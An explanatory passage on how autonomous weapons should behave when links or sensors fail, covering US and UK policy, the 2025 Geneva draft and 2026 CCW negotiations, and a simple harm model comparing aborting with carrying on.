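News coverage up to early December 2026 does not report a new Pentagon directive, so the 2023 directive is still the best public guide to American policy. The Pentagon may be working on another version. If it publishes one, the wording on lost communication links and on ending engagements will show more about its approach to failure than any new definition of "autonomous".

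A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The vote doesn't change the law by itself, but a statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a directive, which the department can rewrite without congressional approval.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover military AI in general, including non-weapon software, and focus on who assesses and accepts the risks. British defence projects have also long written *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Someone who proposes "return to base" as a fallback has to explain why returning is safe for that aircraft at that base.

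### The Geneva draft of December 2025

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. One of these, Amended Protocol II, sets the failure limits for scattered mines. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records wording on which the group had provisionally agreed. Four of its measures bear directly on failures:

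- States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out autonomously.
- A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- States should ensure that someone can switch a weapon off in time "and/or" that it carries a mechanism to destroy, neutralise or deactivate itself.
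- Weapons should operate only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The limit on the number of engagements goes further than the American directive, which limits time and area. The engagement limit is valuable because it works even when nobody notices that the weapon has failed.

The words "and/or" weaken the measure on deactivation. A drone with a remote off switch but no onboard mechanism would satisfy the draft. If an enemy jammed the radio, the switch would stop working, and nothing on board would make the drone harmless. Changing "and/or" to "and" would require both, but a self-destruct mechanism makes little sense on a gun bolted to a ship's deck, which may be why the experts left states a choice.

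It is also unclear whether a fallback counts as changing the mission. A drone that loses its link and flies home is no longer following its operator's last instruction. The sensible reading is that a human made this change beforehand by choosing the fallback, so the drone may go home. But the same reasoning could let a manufacturer program a drone to search a wider area whenever it loses its target, which is presumably what the experts wanted to prevent.

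These four measures are all things that states "should" do, but the draft also contains firmer prohibitions. One forbids using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires "in the circumstances" of the attack. If commanders expect heavy jamming, that is part of the circumstances, so before launching the weapon they would need to know what it does without satellite navigation.

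The draft calls for measures against unintended engagements but does not mention failures to engage a threat, which can endanger people who depend on a weapon for protection. This omission is understandable because the laws of war mainly protect people from attacks. However, a state could follow every measure in the draft and still field a defensive gun that shuts down whenever one sensor fails.

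### What the experts adopted

The experts changed the text before adopting their final report on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, the group's chairman called the agreed elements a "monumental result", according to an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The December draft therefore shows what states were willing to consider, which may be more than they finally accepted.

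Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report that American and Russian diplomats deleted phrases requiring the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The report cites anonymous sources, who said the diplomats had revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post, adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected.

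If the account is right, the loss of the words "predictable and reliable" matters most for fail-safe design. A legal reviewer could have used them to ask how a weapon behaves with a failed sensor or a jammed receiver. Without them, the reviewer must rely on more general duties, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

At the September meeting, Britain warmly welcomed the report. Russia also welcomed it but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the report for understating the progress in the talks but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks whether the states had reached "consensus without agreement"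 on what these weapons are.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One proposal would have had the members negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the changing text:

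1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.
2. On Friday afternoon, a new version offered a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that was.
3. As the talks ran past midnight, the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts.
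5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but it left open the instrument's legal force. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

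The convention probably won't produce a binding rule before 2028 on what an autonomous weapon must do when it fails. States that want one sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as others did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties bind only the states that join them, and Russia and the United States have joined neither.

### Three answers to a failed weapon

Most of the argument in Geneva was about whether to have a treaty, but the drafts and national policies suggest three different answers on what a weapon should do when its software or sensors fail.

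**A failed weapon should become harmless.** The mine treaties take this approach, and humanitarian organisations come closest to applying it to autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and limiting the rest, including by requiring human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument in August 2026.

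The Stop Killer Robots campaign also wants binding rules. In its March statement to the experts, *Box IV* (2026), it asked them to turn the draft into a legally binding instrument. It also wanted to delete a phrase that separated the draft's measures on testing and training from states' legal obligations.

A human can deactivate a faulty weapon, so demanding timely deactivation is not quite the same as demanding that every faulty weapon shut itself down. But if the link to that human has failed, the weapon has to deactivate itself. People who consider deactivation essential therefore have a strong reason to want an onboard mechanism too.

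**It should carry on within its orders.** An army that expects jamming on every mission has little use for a weapon that stops working when it loses its radio link. The American rule of 2012 allowed a drone that lost its link to attack only targets an operator had already selected. Ukraine's security service went further in 2025, when its drones lost their signal, switched to a stored route and attacked.

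This position still needs a clear limit on what the operator has approved. The 2023 directive helps because its definition of a "specific target group" includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a certain model. A drone that loses its link and searches for any tank of that model is choosing its own targets, even if an operator approved the model in advance.

**Each design needs its own justified fallback.** Safety engineers usually work this way. The Pentagon's 2021 guide largely follows this approach, and the British safety case has a similar logic. On this view, whether a faulty weapon should stop depends on the circumstances, just as whether a driver should brake depends on what is behind the car.

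The three answers agree in some cases and conflict in others. The table applies each one strictly to four failures.

| Failure | Become harmless | Carry on within orders | Justify each design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its link on the way to a parked bomber | Abort and make the warhead safe | Attack until the approval expires | Probably attack, if few civilians are nearby |
| A drone loses its link while searching a town | Lock the weapons | Lock the weapons, since nobody has approved a target | Lock the weapons, then choose the safest place to go |
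| A ship's gun loses one of three trackers during a missile attack | Hold fire | Keep firing | Keep firing while the other two agree |
| A classifier is wrong but highly confident | No response, because the weapon detects no fault | No response | Rely on limits that the designers set beforehand |

The bottom row is a problem for all three, because a fallback starts only after something detects a failure. Limits on time, area and the number of attacks still help, and people on every side could support them without agreeing on the rest.

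### Where the positions part

People who want faulty weapons to become harmless mostly worry about unintended engagements. Armed forces also worry about the threats a faulty weapon fails to stop and the attacks it fails to carry out. The ship's gun is the clearest example, because holding fire may protect a friendly aircraft but get the crew killed. Someone who wants faulty weapons to become harmless could reasonably make an exception for defensive guns, but that would mean accepting part of the engineers' argument.

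They also disagree about how long an approval lasts. An army can treat a drone without a link much like an artillery shell, which nobody can call back after firing. The comparison is fair for a one-minute flight to a bridge, but much weaker when the drone has been in the air for an hour and its target may have moved.

The third dispute is over who can check the fallback. Foreign inspectors can examine a battery or a self-destruct charge, and they can understand a rule that applies to every weapon, but they usually can't read a secret safety case. The people who wrote the safety case may also work for the programme that wants the weapon approved. But an enemy can also learn a general rule and exploit it by jamming.

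### What evidence could move them?

Armed forces often cite heavy jamming as a reason to let drones carry on. But the earlier example of 100 drones, put into general terms, shows that the amount of jamming doesn't determine which fallback does less harm. Let *f* be the share of links that fail and *c* the share of attacks that the commander would want to cancel on the way. With *n* drones:

- Aborting loses *f*(1 − *c*)*n* wanted attacks.
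- Carrying on causes *fcn* unwanted attacks.

*f* and *n* cancel, so the ratio of lost attacks to unwanted ones is (1 − *c*)/*c*. Carrying on does less harm only if an unwanted attack is less than (1 − *c*)/*c* times as bad as a lost one.

| Share of attacks the commander would cancel | Carrying on does less harm if an unwanted attack is less than |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 times as bad as a lost one |
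| 5 per cent | 19 times as bad |
| 20 per cent | 4 times as bad |

If links are equally likely to fail in both kinds of attack, more jamming increases both kinds of harm in the same proportion, so it is more useful to know how often targets change or turn out to be wrong. But if jamming makes a drone that aborts nearly useless, the army may fire artillery at the same target instead, which could be worse for people nearby.

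Armies could estimate *c* from drones that stay connected to their operators, such as those that trail an optical fibre. If operators call off one attack in 20 because of something they see during the approach, *c* is about 5 per cent for similar targets. The real figure could be higher, since operators sometimes miss a reason to stop.

Supporters of inert weapons would presumably want outsiders to check what drones hit after losing contact. If investigators confirmed that 300 such drones all hit the intended target, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate of wrong attacks. If they could trace only 200 of the strikes, and all 200 hit the intended target, the bound would rise to 1.5 per cent. Even that would be too low if wrong attacks were harder to trace, for example because nobody filmed them.

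The Geneva draft of December 2025 would help a little, because it requires states to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may break the laws of war. But these mechanisms are "internal", so the army that launched the drone would investigate its own mistakes. The team that studied the M85 bomblet in Lebanon could count duds on the ground after the war, but a drone that destroys the wrong car leaves much less evidence of why it did so.

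Safety engineers would want the particular weapon tested with deliberately introduced faults, in conditions like those it will face. Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI* that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden failures and that relying only on simulation could lead to "catastrophic oversights". Cummings recommends physical test ranges for military AI and standard test methods that countries develop together. Shared methods would let outsiders compare two weapons' fallbacks without seeing their software.

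Some people object in principle to a machine choosing whom to kill, and would still object if tests showed that it never made a mistake. The Irish Times' report includes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". This objection is a reason to restrict or ban the weapon, but it doesn't determine what an existing one should do when its camera freezes.
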